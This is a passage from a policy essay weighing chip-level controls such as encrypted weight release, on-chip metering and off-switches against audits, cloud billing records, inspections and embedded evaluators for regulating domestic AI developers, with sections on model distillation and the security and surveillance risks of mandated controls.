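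The key service logs each time it releases the key, so an unexpected entry can reveal an attempted theft. For an especially dangerous model, the developer can keep the service offline and connect it only when a server needs the key. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* notes that attestation is usually a one-time event at start-up, so it doesn't delay individual requests. Withholding the key therefore wouldn't stop a server already running the model, unless the loader had to renew its permission from time to time.

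The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient choice, but an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could rewrite the access policy and decrypt the weights. Running the key service inside protected hardware prevents this attack, though it is harder to build.

The loader is the other weak point, since a faulty or malicious one could send the weights out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the parties involved to be able to read the loader's source code, build it independently and check that the result matches the version in use. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a loader that accepts only programs the company's engineers have reviewed and signed. Most of the software for serving the model stays outside the loader, so engineers can change it often without endangering the weights.

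Key release conflicts with metering. Confidential computing turns off the chip's performance counters while it handles protected data, because an attacker might use their readings to learn about the weights. Ansari would use those same counters for cheap domestic metering. A regulator who wanted both functions would probably need a meter inside the protected part of the hardware.

### Where readable weights remain

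Key release protects a finished model in storage and while it answers requests. In ordinary training, the weights are unencrypted, and the developer regularly saves copies in case something goes wrong. Researchers then load the weights to fine-tune the model, debug it or study how it works. An intruder who can't decrypt the official file may look for one of these copies or a forgotten backup.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest two remedies. The developer can tighten security on the training servers and destroy the unencrypted copy of the finished model once it has encrypted it. Or it can train the model inside protected hardware, so that even its own staff never see the weights. The second would be much harder, since training chips exchange data constantly and every link between them would need protection. O'Gara and colleagues point out that encrypted links could both verify which chips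 took part in a run and protect the weights during it. Regulators and developers might therefore both have a use for such links.

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels. A later white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarises the top two, SL4 and SL5, as meant to withstand attackers from state-sponsored groups to the most capable nations. RAND recommends these levels for models with dangerous capabilities, and strongly recommends confidential computing for them when it is available. The protected hardware must resist physical attack, its keys must be created and kept inside it, and the code must be audited and signed. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) says its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report, so the white paper isn't an independent endorsement.

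By Anthropic's own account, the design it described in June 2025 did not fully meet the physical-security condition. The technology for sharing encrypted memory between a server and an AI chip was not yet well established, so the company planned to rely on its cloud suppliers to secure the data centre and some of the underlying software.

No version of key release stops a complicit developer. Nvidia emphasises that in its design the company supplying the model controls the keys. That company could approve a loader that copies the weights out, authorise chips in any country or quietly keep a plaintext copy. Unlike a meter or an operating licence, which restrains the developer, key release protects the developer's property from others.

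Anthropic says it is exploring arrangements for other parties to check the trusted code and run independent key servers, which would let it give stronger assurances of confidentiality. If a regulator ran one of these key servers, it could stop new servers from loading a dangerous model. But this would work only if the developer had no readable copy of the model, and developers normally have many.

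### Copying a model without its weights

A rival can also copy much of what a model does through distillation, which means sending prompts to one model and using the answers to train another. The technique is common and often legitimate. OpenAI, for example, offers customers tools for making specialised versions of its models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, uses "adversarial" for large-scale copying by a foreign adversary's developers, who get access by using false identities or evading other controls.

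The scale seems considerable. CNAS cites Anthropic's claim that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that these contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Google reported more than 100,000 prompts in a single campaign to extract a model's step-by-step reasoning.

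Much of this evidence comes from the companies whose models were copied, and CNAS sometimes overstates it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune its R1 model on worked examples. CNAS says the copied total is "orders of magnitude" larger, even divided among the three companies that did the copying. But an equal split of Lambert's range gives each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times the R1 figure. CNAS concedes that nobody can measure precisely how much the copying helped, because that would require training the same model with and without the copied data.

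Key release would not have blocked any of these exchanges, because the requests went to authorised chips running approved software and the weights never left those chips. According to CNAS, signs that can expose distillation include the content of the prompts, the identity behind an account, the network the account connects from and its behaviour over time. Companies can look for all of these without any new function in the chip.

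Confidential computing could even make some signs of distillation harder to see. Amazon's cloud service already promises customers that it won't share their prompts or the model's answers with the model's developer, and CNAS thinks this may hide distillation. When a model runs in confidential mode on a customer's own premises, its developer can't see the prompts or answers either. The developer could limit the risk by choosing those customers carefully and restricting how much each can use the model.

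The US government is treating distillation as a separate problem. In April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum on "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns by foreign entities, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible. A commentary in Just Security argues that companies' own defences won't deter Chinese laboratories. If so, the government has reason to act against distillation, but the case for encrypting weights is no stronger.

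Spies can also take the knowledge needed to build a model. Lohn (2026) testified to a congressional commission on China that China may want to steal training algorithms and the tacit knowledge of how to train a model, as well as weights and chips. Engineers need this knowledge to do their jobs, so a company can't keep it inside a chip. The clearest recent case of insider theft involved documents that encrypting model weights would not have protected. Jones (2026) reports that a court convicted Linwei Ding in January over the theft of Google's confidential chip designs.

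### Signature checks and open-weight models

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, run and adapt. Key release doesn't affect these open-weight models, because their developers have no reason to encrypt them. A refusal rule would affect every model that someone tries to run on a governed chip.

Gomes reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Users often fine-tune a model or compress it to fit on cheaper hardware. Changing a single weight invalidates the original signature, so each modified version would need a new one. The original developer can't vouch for strangers' changes. If a government agency did the signing instead, it would in effect be licensing software, and a university laboratory might have to wait for approval before running an experiment.

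Supporters might reply that modified models are exactly what a regulator should worry about. Gomes cites work by Qi and colleagues, who weakened a model's safety training with ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. A chip that rejected unsigned changes would reject that model. But it would also reject a hospital's harmless adaptation, and a signer would have to test each version to tell harmful changes from harmless ones.

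A regulator could instead give chips a list of stolen models to block. This would spare legitimate open-weight models, but a thief could easily evade it by altering a few weights to change the fingerprint that the chip checks. Looser matching might catch slightly altered copies, but it could also block legitimate models that resemble the stolen one.

Gomes prefers a narrower rule, under which only the most capable models would have to run in attested deployments that prevent unauthorised copying, and chips would keep signed records of large training runs. Gomes intends these controls as a safer alternative to restricting open weights. But the paper equates open weights with being able to run and adapt a model without depending on a central provider, and a top model that could run only in approved deployments would no longer be open in that sense.

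The rule would also have to account for older chips, which Gomes expects to remain in use for years. Many users of small open-weight models don't need data-centre chips, because compressed versions run on consumer hardware. If the rule covered only new data-centre chips, some users would move to chips it didn't cover, where a regulator could see less of what they were doing. Extending it to gaming cards and laptops would inconvenience far more people, and a thief could still run stolen weights on Chinese chips.

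### What companies use, and whether they need a law

Chipmakers have already built much of the hardware for key release, although no law requires it. Nvidia offered confidential computing on the H100 and extended it in its next generation, Blackwell, to as many as eight linked GPUs. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 system, announced in January 2026, encrypts the links among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. Nvidia claims up to 98 percent of normal performance, depending on the workload.

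Companies mostly use confidential computing to place models on machines they don't control. In 2025, Nvidia and Google announced that customers could run Google's Gemini models on their own premises in confidential mode. Dell and SpaceXAI similarly use Blackwell chips to protect proprietary weights. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, a Canadian developer, describes the company's encrypted service and explains that protection must extend to the GPU because weights and prompts pass through its memory.

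Besides preventing theft, tying weights to authorised chips gives developers a new market. A bank or hospital that won't send its data to a developer's servers can run the model in its own data centre. Nvidia recommends delivering the weights to such customers fully encrypted. In the design described in Nvidia's *Architecture Summary*, the operator of the machines can start or stop the service but can't read the model or the customer's data. The forum essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that once weights and users' queries share the same protection, a thief has to break it to get either. A developer can therefore justify part of the cost as a service to customers.

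There is less public evidence of developers protecting their most valuable internal copies this way. In June 2025, Anthropic said its work in this area was early and that it was too soon to predict which designs or features would result. Nvidia now offers a "confidential bare-metal" option for AI laboratories that want to shut out the data centre's owner. It advertises protection for training data as well as finished models, but the customer examples on its product page involve running models, not training them. A training run on 100,000 chips would need about 1,400 Vera Rubin systems, and the links between them would need protection as well as those inside each one.

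Developers seem likely to adopt key release for models that customers hold, because it helps them make sales. They have less commercial reason to protect weights during training. Keeping unencrypted weights from researchers earns no revenue and slows their work, so a company that did it might fall behind one that didn't. A developer also wouldn't suffer all the harm from a theft. If criminals used a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals would suffer most of it.

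That is a reasonable argument for a legal duty to protect weights, but the duty need not include a chip mandate. Congress could go beyond the FRONTIER Act's cybersecurity provision and require an SL4 standard for models with specified dangerous capabilities. Auditors could then inspect the loader and the key service's logs, and search for stray unencrypted copies. The hardware would keep the cloud operator from accessing the weights and give auditors signed evidence. The developer would still face penalties for authorising the wrong chips or leaving a readable copy on a researcher's server.

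Requiring chipmakers to support confidential computing would help most where their hardware still lacks it. In 2025 Anthropic said that not all AI chips fully supported it, and urged designers to add it. Large developers can put some pressure on suppliers themselves, since they buy enormous quantities of chips and several design their own. If that failed, Congress could require the function in new data-centre chips and leave the developer in control of the keys. The requirement would not need to give the government power to switch chips off.

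## The case that auditors, records and inspections are enough

A government may be able to control AI developers on its own soil without adding new functions to their chips. It knows who the companies are and where their data centres are. It can subpoena their records, question their staff under oath, send inspectors into their buildings and prosecute anyone who lies. Inspectors enforcing a treaty in a rival state would have few of these powers, which is why many designers of chip-level mechanisms want hardware to substitute for them.

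There are also very few companies to watch. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the number worldwide at five to ten, and expects frontier training runs only once or twice a year. A company trying to hide one would need hundreds of employees, and the firms that sold it electricity and chips, to keep quiet.

### Records held by other companies

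When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider already logs which chips it uses and for how long, how those chips connect to one another and how much power they draw. Providers need this information for billing and maintenance, and to catch fraud.

A cloud provider's bill puts an upper limit on how much training the customer can have done on that provider's machines. At 10^15 operations a second, an H100 performs at most 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour. A customer billed for 10 million H100-hours therefore can't have used more than 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or about twice as much with the chip's faster, less precise arithmetic. Both figures are below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size at 40 percent of peak speed would take about 70 million chip-hours, which an auditor comparing the bills with the developer's report could hardly miss. Egan and Heim, whose work Ansari cites, suggest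 that providers warn the regulator when a customer reaches set fractions of a threshold, which providers could do without looking at the customer's code or data.

Bills are less useful if nobody knows who is behind an account. Under identity checks like those at banks, a provider would have to find out who owns and runs a customer and what it wants the chips for. These checks would matter little for OpenAI or Google, but they could expose a front company. Providers would also need to share information, because a customer could split its work among them. Ansari cites a RAND model in which the 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP used to train BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, could have passed as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP.

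Providers can also estimate what kind of work a customer is doing. Training produces characteristic patterns of power use, network traffic and memory traffic, which software can learn to recognise. In tests covering ten types of model, such software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy. If training is rare, that accuracy still produces many false alarms. If 50 of a provider's 1,000 jobs were training runs, and the software were right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of job, it would flag about 48 of each, so half its alarms would be false. An auditor could cope with this by examining only the largest jobs.

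Evasion is a bigger problem. The customers in these tests weren't trying to fool the software, and nobody has systematically tested how accurate it remains when they are. One way to disguise training is to have the machines exchange results less often. The scattered machines that trained the model INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

For rented chips, the cloud provider can also suspend the customer's account, which is close to having an off-switch. Providers already do this for other breaches of their terms. To require a suspension, the regulator needs only an order that binds the provider.

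### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Inspectors can check things that a bill leaves out. They can count the machines in a data centre, compare serial numbers with purchase records, read the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips, and ask engineers to explain any gaps. Ansari rates such visits as possible now, though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. A more demanding version would include visits at short notice, destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception. Brundage and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, consider that level of assurance not yet feasible, but a regulator dealing with a listed American company may not need it.

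Belfield would combine inspections with regular, anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. An auditor could check these reports by sending a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use. Inspectors could later compare the reports with what they found on site. Belfield treats inspection and hardware as complementary, since he also imagines inspectors checking that nobody has tampered with any security features in the chips.

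Whistleblowers can reveal intentions, which rarely appear in logs. An engineer may know that a manager told staff to leave a cluster out of a report. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who disclose serious risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. Once an employee shows a violation, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its conduct, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. KALW's *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short* (2026) reports that some internet freedom advocates think lobbying left these protections too weak to be effective. Legislators could strengthen them without waiting for new hardware.

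### Ansari's comparison of 20 mechanisms

Ansari makes the broadest comparison of these tools with chip-level mechanisms, reviewing policy and engineering literature from 2022 to 2026 and merging overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor the use of compute, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Ansari rates each mechanism's readiness by its most advanced publicly described version, and takes the more cautious view where sources disagree. Some mechanisms appear at several readiness levels because some versions are further along than others.

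| Readiness | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Products or working prototypes exist | Cloud records; workload classification with cooperative customers; coarse power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; cloud access control; export controls; compute licensing based on reports |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Workload classification that resists evasion; customer identity checks; location tracking by software; chip registries; attestation using commercial hardware; external limits on cluster size; controls on chipmaking supplies |
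| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering; attestation of workloads; proof of training; FlexHEG; attestation that resists hostile states; off-switches; remote disablement; licensing enforced in hardware |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Training runs that need several parties' signatures; networking limits built into chips; remote disablement that other countries would accept |

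Ansari then rates how well each mechanism suits domestic regulation, a bilateral agreement, a multilateral treaty and industry self-regulation. For domestic regulation, Ansari gives the top mark to cloud records, workload classification, identity checks, workload attestation, cloud access control and compute licensing. Physical inspection gets the middle mark, and off-switches and remote disablement get the lowest. Off-switches do get the top mark for a treaty. Ansari concludes that cloud records, identity checks, workload classification and access control are enough for the regimes set up by the EU AI Act and President Biden's revoked order. Neither regime required a training licence, so this conclusion is mainly about reporting.

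These ratings are one author's judgement. Ansari acknowledges that they don't come from a formal expert survey or an independent review, and that the paper doesn't cover costs or who would support each mechanism. Some ratings are also hard to reconcile. Workload attestation gets the top mark for domestic use even though it still needs research, and identity checks are "near-term" in one place and already deployable in another.

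Development time explains the low domestic ratings for off-switches more convincingly than sovereignty, which is Ansari's main objection to remote disablement. A regulator could get a court order now, whereas an off-switch would need years of development. Sovereignty isn't at issue between an American regulator and a cluster in Texas.

### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would have people do much of what supporters of chip-level enforcement want hardware to do. In a September 2026 essay, he called on every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, who would check whether the company followed its stated practices, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks companies will find it easier to set common standards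 if permanent evaluators can verify them. Shavit hoped chips would give competitors the same reassurance.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. He proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors, and pacing of the frontier. None of these is a chip-level mechanism. One possible speed limit, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. An evaluator could check compliance by finding out when the company finished the model and reading a sample of the tasks researchers had given it.

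Amodei supports hardware measures against China. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the Chip Security Act among the bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the rules for American companies, since Anthropic would have to obey them and might well prefer inspections to a government off-switch.

Zvi writes that AI companies are letting evaluators in but withholding some of the promised access, partly to protect intellectual property. He also thinks a company could easily write a risk report that met a legal requirement without being candid. His example is Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework for SB 53 and kept its own separate policy.

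Verification is a weak part of California's SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that the law gives officials no systematic way to check compliance, so they must depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (Stanford Law School, 2026) adds that the law does not require an independent audit or create a dedicated regulator. Ziosi and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, agree that California needs a stronger system for evaluating companies' claims and fuller reporting of serious incidents to the government. But they regard the law as a critical first step because it will produce evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules.

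California has begun to build a system for auditing AI developers. Two laws signed in September 2026 create a register of AI auditors and a category of state-approved verification organisations. Auditors must keep their reports for ten years, and they can't assign anyone who was responsible for the audited work at the company within the previous 12 months. But the laws don't require developers to be audited, and registration becomes compulsory only in 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The governor has since brought some deadlines forward by about a year.

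On 18 November, California's governor released recommendations that would require independent verification during training, development and deployment, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The company itself would therefore carry out any shutdown, after an outsider had checked that it could.

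### Auditing how a company uses its compute

Auditors could also enforce limits on what a company does with its chips. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose several such limits in *How to pace the US frontier*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. They worked on the proposals for less than a week and call them tentative.

The simplest proposal is a temporary ban on improving frontier models. A government could enforce it by making companies devote all their compute to serving outside customers. A milder rule would reserve at least 70 percent of compute for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else. Alternatively, companies could use a model for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. Under the most ambitious proposal, outside assessors would estimate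 the existential risk from each company's work, and the government could cap that risk at, say, 1 percent a month.

Under the 70 and 25 percent rule, a company with 100,000 H100s would have 5,000 left for improving its models. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 580 days on those chips, compared with 29 days on the whole cluster. A company with a million H100s would have 50,000 left and could finish the same run in about two months. The rule slows every company by a similar factor but sets no absolute limit on any model, which is presumably why Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure capabilities and adjust the percentages.

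Auditors would have trouble telling safety research from work that makes models more powerful, since the same experiment may do both. Lifland and colleagues would address this by requiring companies to publish the results and, with approved exceptions, the code. A company that used its safety allowance to improve its models would then pay for the work and have to share it with every competitor. Auditors would mostly check that the company had published everything, and they could read the original records if something looked wrong. Lifland and colleagues would start the allowance at 5 percent and raise it once the system worked.

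The rule requires auditors to know how a company divides its chips among jobs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the split between training and serving users among the things outsiders can verify now or in the near future. Auditors could compare the logs with customers' bills and the volume of answers the company sent out. This would be harder if the company served its models to other parts of its own business, because it would be on both sides of the transaction.

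Lifland and colleagues claim that the US government could impose pacing with "essentially no further preparation". This is reasonable on technical grounds, since a ban on training needs no new chips and a few dozen auditors could start reading logs at once. The claim is less convincing on legal grounds. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project site objects that no existing statute mentions compute allocation or training runs, and that an agency often needs 12 to 24 months to write a rule. Another replies that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Lifland and colleagues concede that some of their proposals may need congressional approval. However, a government would need much the same authority to impose these limits through chips, and it would also have to wait for the chips.

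### Selling new chips only to companies that cooperate

Belfield suggests another way to make a reluctant company comply. Governments could let companies buy large numbers of advanced chips only if they joined the regulatory scheme. At first a company would have to notify the government before a frontier training run, and later it might need to submit a risk assessment or get approval. It would also have to protect its model weights, admit auditors and share its safety tests. A company that refused couldn't buy enough chips to train its next model.

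The threat of a cutoff in chip sales is serious because a frontier developer constantly needs new chips. Chipmakers sell mostly to a few large buyers, so officials could enforce a cutoff through sales records and a list of approved customers. Congress would probably have to create this power, since export law does not govern ordinary sales inside the United States. The cutoff would also have to cover the factories that make chips for Google and other companies that design their own.

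Conditional access works slowly, however, because it doesn't affect chips a company already has. A developer with 100,000 H100s could complete the 29-day run before it missed a delivery. The prospect of losing future chips might still deter it, because it would risk having to compete for years with ageing hardware for the sake of one unlawful model.

### Where supporters of hardware have an answer

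Supporters of chip-level enforcement can reply that much of this evidence comes from the company under investigation. Cloud records offer an independent check only on rented chips, and companies such as Google and Meta train mainly in their own data centres. Ansari acknowledges that neither cloud records nor cloud access control covers privately owned machines, which is a large gap in a finding about the biggest developers. Cloud providers may not be neutral either, since Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI and Amazon has one in Anthropic.

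A regulator could still obtain independent records about data centres that developers own. Chip suppliers know how many processors they delivered, and power companies meter the electricity. With their servers and cooling, 100,000 H100s would use more than 100 megawatts. A regulator could use these records to find an undeclared data centre, but not to tell whether a declared one was training a new model or serving customers. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would mistake other heavy computing for AI training.

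Auditors may also depend on the companies they audit. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the auditor register, points out that evaluators sign contracts with the developers they evaluate. An evaluator who upsets a client may lose the next contract or the chance of a job there. Such moves are common because the field is small. One co-author of the Carnegie study has since joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Lifland and colleagues expect companies to press assessors to call their models safe. They prefer compute limits in this respect because a breach is easier to prove than a biased judgement about risk.

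Developers can also withdraw auditors' access when it matters most. Another commenter on the AI Futures Project site says that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has employee-level access at Anthropic only as long as the company allows it. A reply contrasts this with bank examiners, who have a statutory right to arrive unannounced. Congress could give AI auditors the same right, pay them from a fee on developers and let a regulator assign them. None of these measures would require chip-level enforcement, but under the voluntary White House accord the companies still choose their auditors.

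Officials may be too slow. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework under which the government would test models before release but could not block their release. If the testers missed their deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the test would matter only if the agency had enough staff and equipment to keep up. The quarterly risk summaries required by SB 53 could arrive weeks after a 29-day run had ended. An evaluator working in the building could notice the run on its first day, and a judge can issue a temporary order within hours. The delay would then depend mainly on whether the evaluator had to report it and whether an official was ready to act.

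### When hardware would add something

A chip-level mechanism would be most useful to auditors who had to rely on logs from machines the company owned. Signed readings from the chips would make those logs harder to falsify. The readings would be especially helpful under a rule like the 70 and 25 percent split, because a small team can't watch a million chips day and night. They would have to cover every chip and distinguish training from other work. Inspectors would still have to look for machines missing from the list.

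Signed readings could also settle some disputes over secrecy, since they can show a company's total compute without exposing its training code. But evaluators would still need access to learn how the company trained a model or which tests it skipped. Congress could require that access and punish evaluators who leak, so it would have to decide whether the added secrecy is worth the cost of new hardware.

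A chip-level off-switch would add more than measuring chip use only if a company was likely to keep training after an order to stop, and if the switch worked faster than officials could. Larger clusters leave officials less time to act. A million H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days, so even week-long operating licences could expire too late to stop it. An inspector with a court order might still stop the run before such a licence expired.

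## The case against mandated controls in domestic chips

Inspectors and courts can do much of what supporters want chips to do, so supporters have to justify a mandate's side effects as well as its cost. Opponents think the side effects are bad enough to rule it out. Anyone who steals a regulator's keys could misuse the controls, and a government that can monitor or stop a company's computations may do so for reasons unrelated to safety.

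### Ball's argument

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center, accepts much of the case for governing AI through chips. He thinks American export controls have worked reasonably well against China. But those controls exist to deny computing power to a rival, and he sees no sense in denying it to the American economy.

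A domestic mechanism would therefore have to police how people use chips. Ball imagines one that examines a chip's calculations and blocks malicious uses of a model. He sees some appeal in this because developers of open-weight models can't monitor how others use them, but the chips could. He rejects it because it would be, at the least, a government-mandated security weakness in all frontier AI hardware. At worst, it would let the government spy on everything those chips computed.

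Ball's evidence comes from telephone networks. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires telephone companies to make their networks tappable by police. Hackers linked to China later broke into American telecommunications systems, and he, citing the Wall Street Journal, attributes their success at least partly to the wiretap function. He also expects a mandate to push some users into an underground market, since people can already run sophisticated models on consumer hardware.

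Ball argues against a chip that inspects what a model is doing, but most designs for enforcing training rules do much less. A meter that counts operations never reads a prompt, so his fear of surveillance applies to it only weakly. His point about security applies to more of the designs, though the danger depends on what an intruder could make the chip do.

He would rather regulate companies than hardware. Under his plan, developers could opt in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. He does support one bargain on data centres, in which the government relaxes permit rules for large clusters that meet strict cybersecurity standards.

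### Nvidia's position, and how far it has moved

Nvidia makes a similar objection more bluntly. Its August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, calls kill switches a gift to hackers and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the company published the statement in English and Chinese a week after Chinese regulators summoned its executives over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia was therefore reassuring Chinese customers as well as lobbying Washington.

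The statement's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993. Officials would have kept a copy of each chip's key so that they could read intercepted messages. The precedent is a stronger argument against surveillance than against licensing, because a key that signs chip licences doesn't decrypt anything. Clipper's best-known flaw, which the researcher Matt Blaze published in 1994, also let users evade the government's access but didn't let hackers in. Clipper is still a warning for supporters of a mandate, because the government lost the public's trust over a control that a determined user could defeat.

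In its statement, Nvidia accepts monitoring software if the customer chooses and controls it. In December 2025 the company announced such a tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, and described it as read-only and unable to change how a chip operates. "There is no kill switch," it said in a statement quoted by Wccftech. The tool became generally available in May 2026, with attestation to confirm the chips' integrity.

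The 30 November package made the tool compulsory for specialised AI cloud companies ("neoclouds") outside the United States. Bloomberg's reporters called it a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer Congress's questions about how the company's chips had reached China.

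Nvidia's announcement changes little for domestic rules. The company no longer insists on consent from one group of foreign customers, but American data centres are exempt and the tool still can't stop a chip. The tool covers just over 100,000 GPUs, about as many as a single large training cluster. Nvidia has not withdrawn its objection to kill switches in the announcement.

### Stolen keys and lost keys

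Much of the security argument depends on whether a mechanism only reports or can also stop a chip. Someone who stole the keys to a reporting system might forge readings or learn how busy a company was, but if the mechanism could stop chips, the thief might be able to interrupt a hospital's service or an entire cloud.

The damage a thief could do by copying the signing key depends on the design. Under Petrie's firmware licences, a chip runs only while it has a signed permission. The thief could keep unlicensed chips running, but he couldn't turn off anyone's chips remotely. Petrie's chips reject any licence numbered below the last one they used, so a thief who also had access to a developer's servers could install a forged licence with the highest possible number and lock out every genuine licence that followed. Petrie's alternative, in which the chip generates a random number for each request,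 prevents this attack. FlexHEG would be a more valuable target, because whoever could sign its updates could change the rules the chips enforce.

Losing the key, or the service that uses it, could be more disruptive than theft. If the regulator could not sign renewals, each chip would stop when its licence ran out. The month-long training run described earlier would need 500,000 licences, so the regulator would have to keep an automated service running day and night. Ball doubts that governments are good at this kind of work. He describes the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, as underfunded and dependent on outdated computer systems.

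Supporters would split the key among several custodians. Suppose five organisations each hold a share and any three can sign a licence. If each share has a 2 percent chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that at least three are stolen is about 1 in 13,000, compared with 1 in 50 for a single key. Licences could also still be signed if any two shares were lost. But the calculation assumes that the thefts are independent, and they wouldn't be if all five custodians used the same vulnerable software. Clipper also had split keys, with two federal agencies each holding half. Splitting the key doesn't protect against a flaw in the chip that lets an attacker do without the key.

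Chipmakers already hold a similarly dangerous key, which signs their firmware. A thief who stole it could load malicious software onto chips that accepted the maker's signature. A licensing system would therefore add a second valuable target. This is a weaker objection than Nvidia's, but still a valid one.

### Surveillance of lawful users

Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who would check the data from chips, how they would keep it secure and whether it would expose trade secrets. They would let chips collect only a few facts, such as whether a training run exceeded a compute threshold, but they also suggest taking snapshots of the model weights. The weights are the developer's most valuable secret, and a regulator that needs only the total compute used should collect nothing else.

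Even if chips reported only totals, weekly readings would show officials when a company had begun a large training run, information that its competitors and investors would value. Longer reporting periods would make a leak less valuable but would delay the discovery of a breach of the rules.

A regulator could exempt small clusters. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so California and Congress could ignore it and miss little, though Europe's lower threshold would call for a lower cut-off. Most university laboratories could be exempt under either cut-off. But the regulator would need to know how many chips were working together. It could rely on the owner's word, which requires no chip-level mechanism, or have the chips record their connections, which means collecting more data about the owners it meant to exempt.

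Opponents also doubt that an exemption would last. Ball points to the export controls, which began in 2022 as narrow restrictions and within about two years had become an attempt to regulate large data centres around the world. How far the rules could expand depends partly on the hardware. Officials can't order a simple counter to read prompts, because it has no access to them. FlexHEG's secure processor handles everything that enters or leaves the chip, and a signed update can change its rules. Civil libertarians should worry most about this flexibility, which is also what attracts FlexHEG's supporters.

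### Punishing a company, or favouring one

A government could hurt a company by renewing its chips' licences late. If a developer's 100,000 chips were worth $2 an hour each, a shutdown would cost it $4.8 million a day, and the losses would probably start before a judge had heard the case. Officials could blame the delay on a technical problem. They couldn't shut down chips with a counter, although they could still leak its readings or use them as a pretext for an investigation.

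Besides vindictive politicians, Ball worries about every profession that AI threatens, including lawyers, doctors and teachers. He expects a central AI regulator to become a chokepoint where they could lobby for rules that make AI less useful. If every large chip needed a licence, these groups would have something very valuable to attach conditions to.

Favouritism is a concern in Washington. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a frontier model, and the same department decides where Nvidia may sell its chips. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, stepped down briefly in November. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports his disclosure that President Trump called him twice during his absence and that Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate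 Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren's allegations that the president had intervened to get Huang his job back and that Commerce had reportedly silenced investigators looking into one of the company's customers. Warren is a political opponent, and neither allegation involves a chip-level switch. But Huang's own account describes an unusually close relationship between an administration and a company it regulates.

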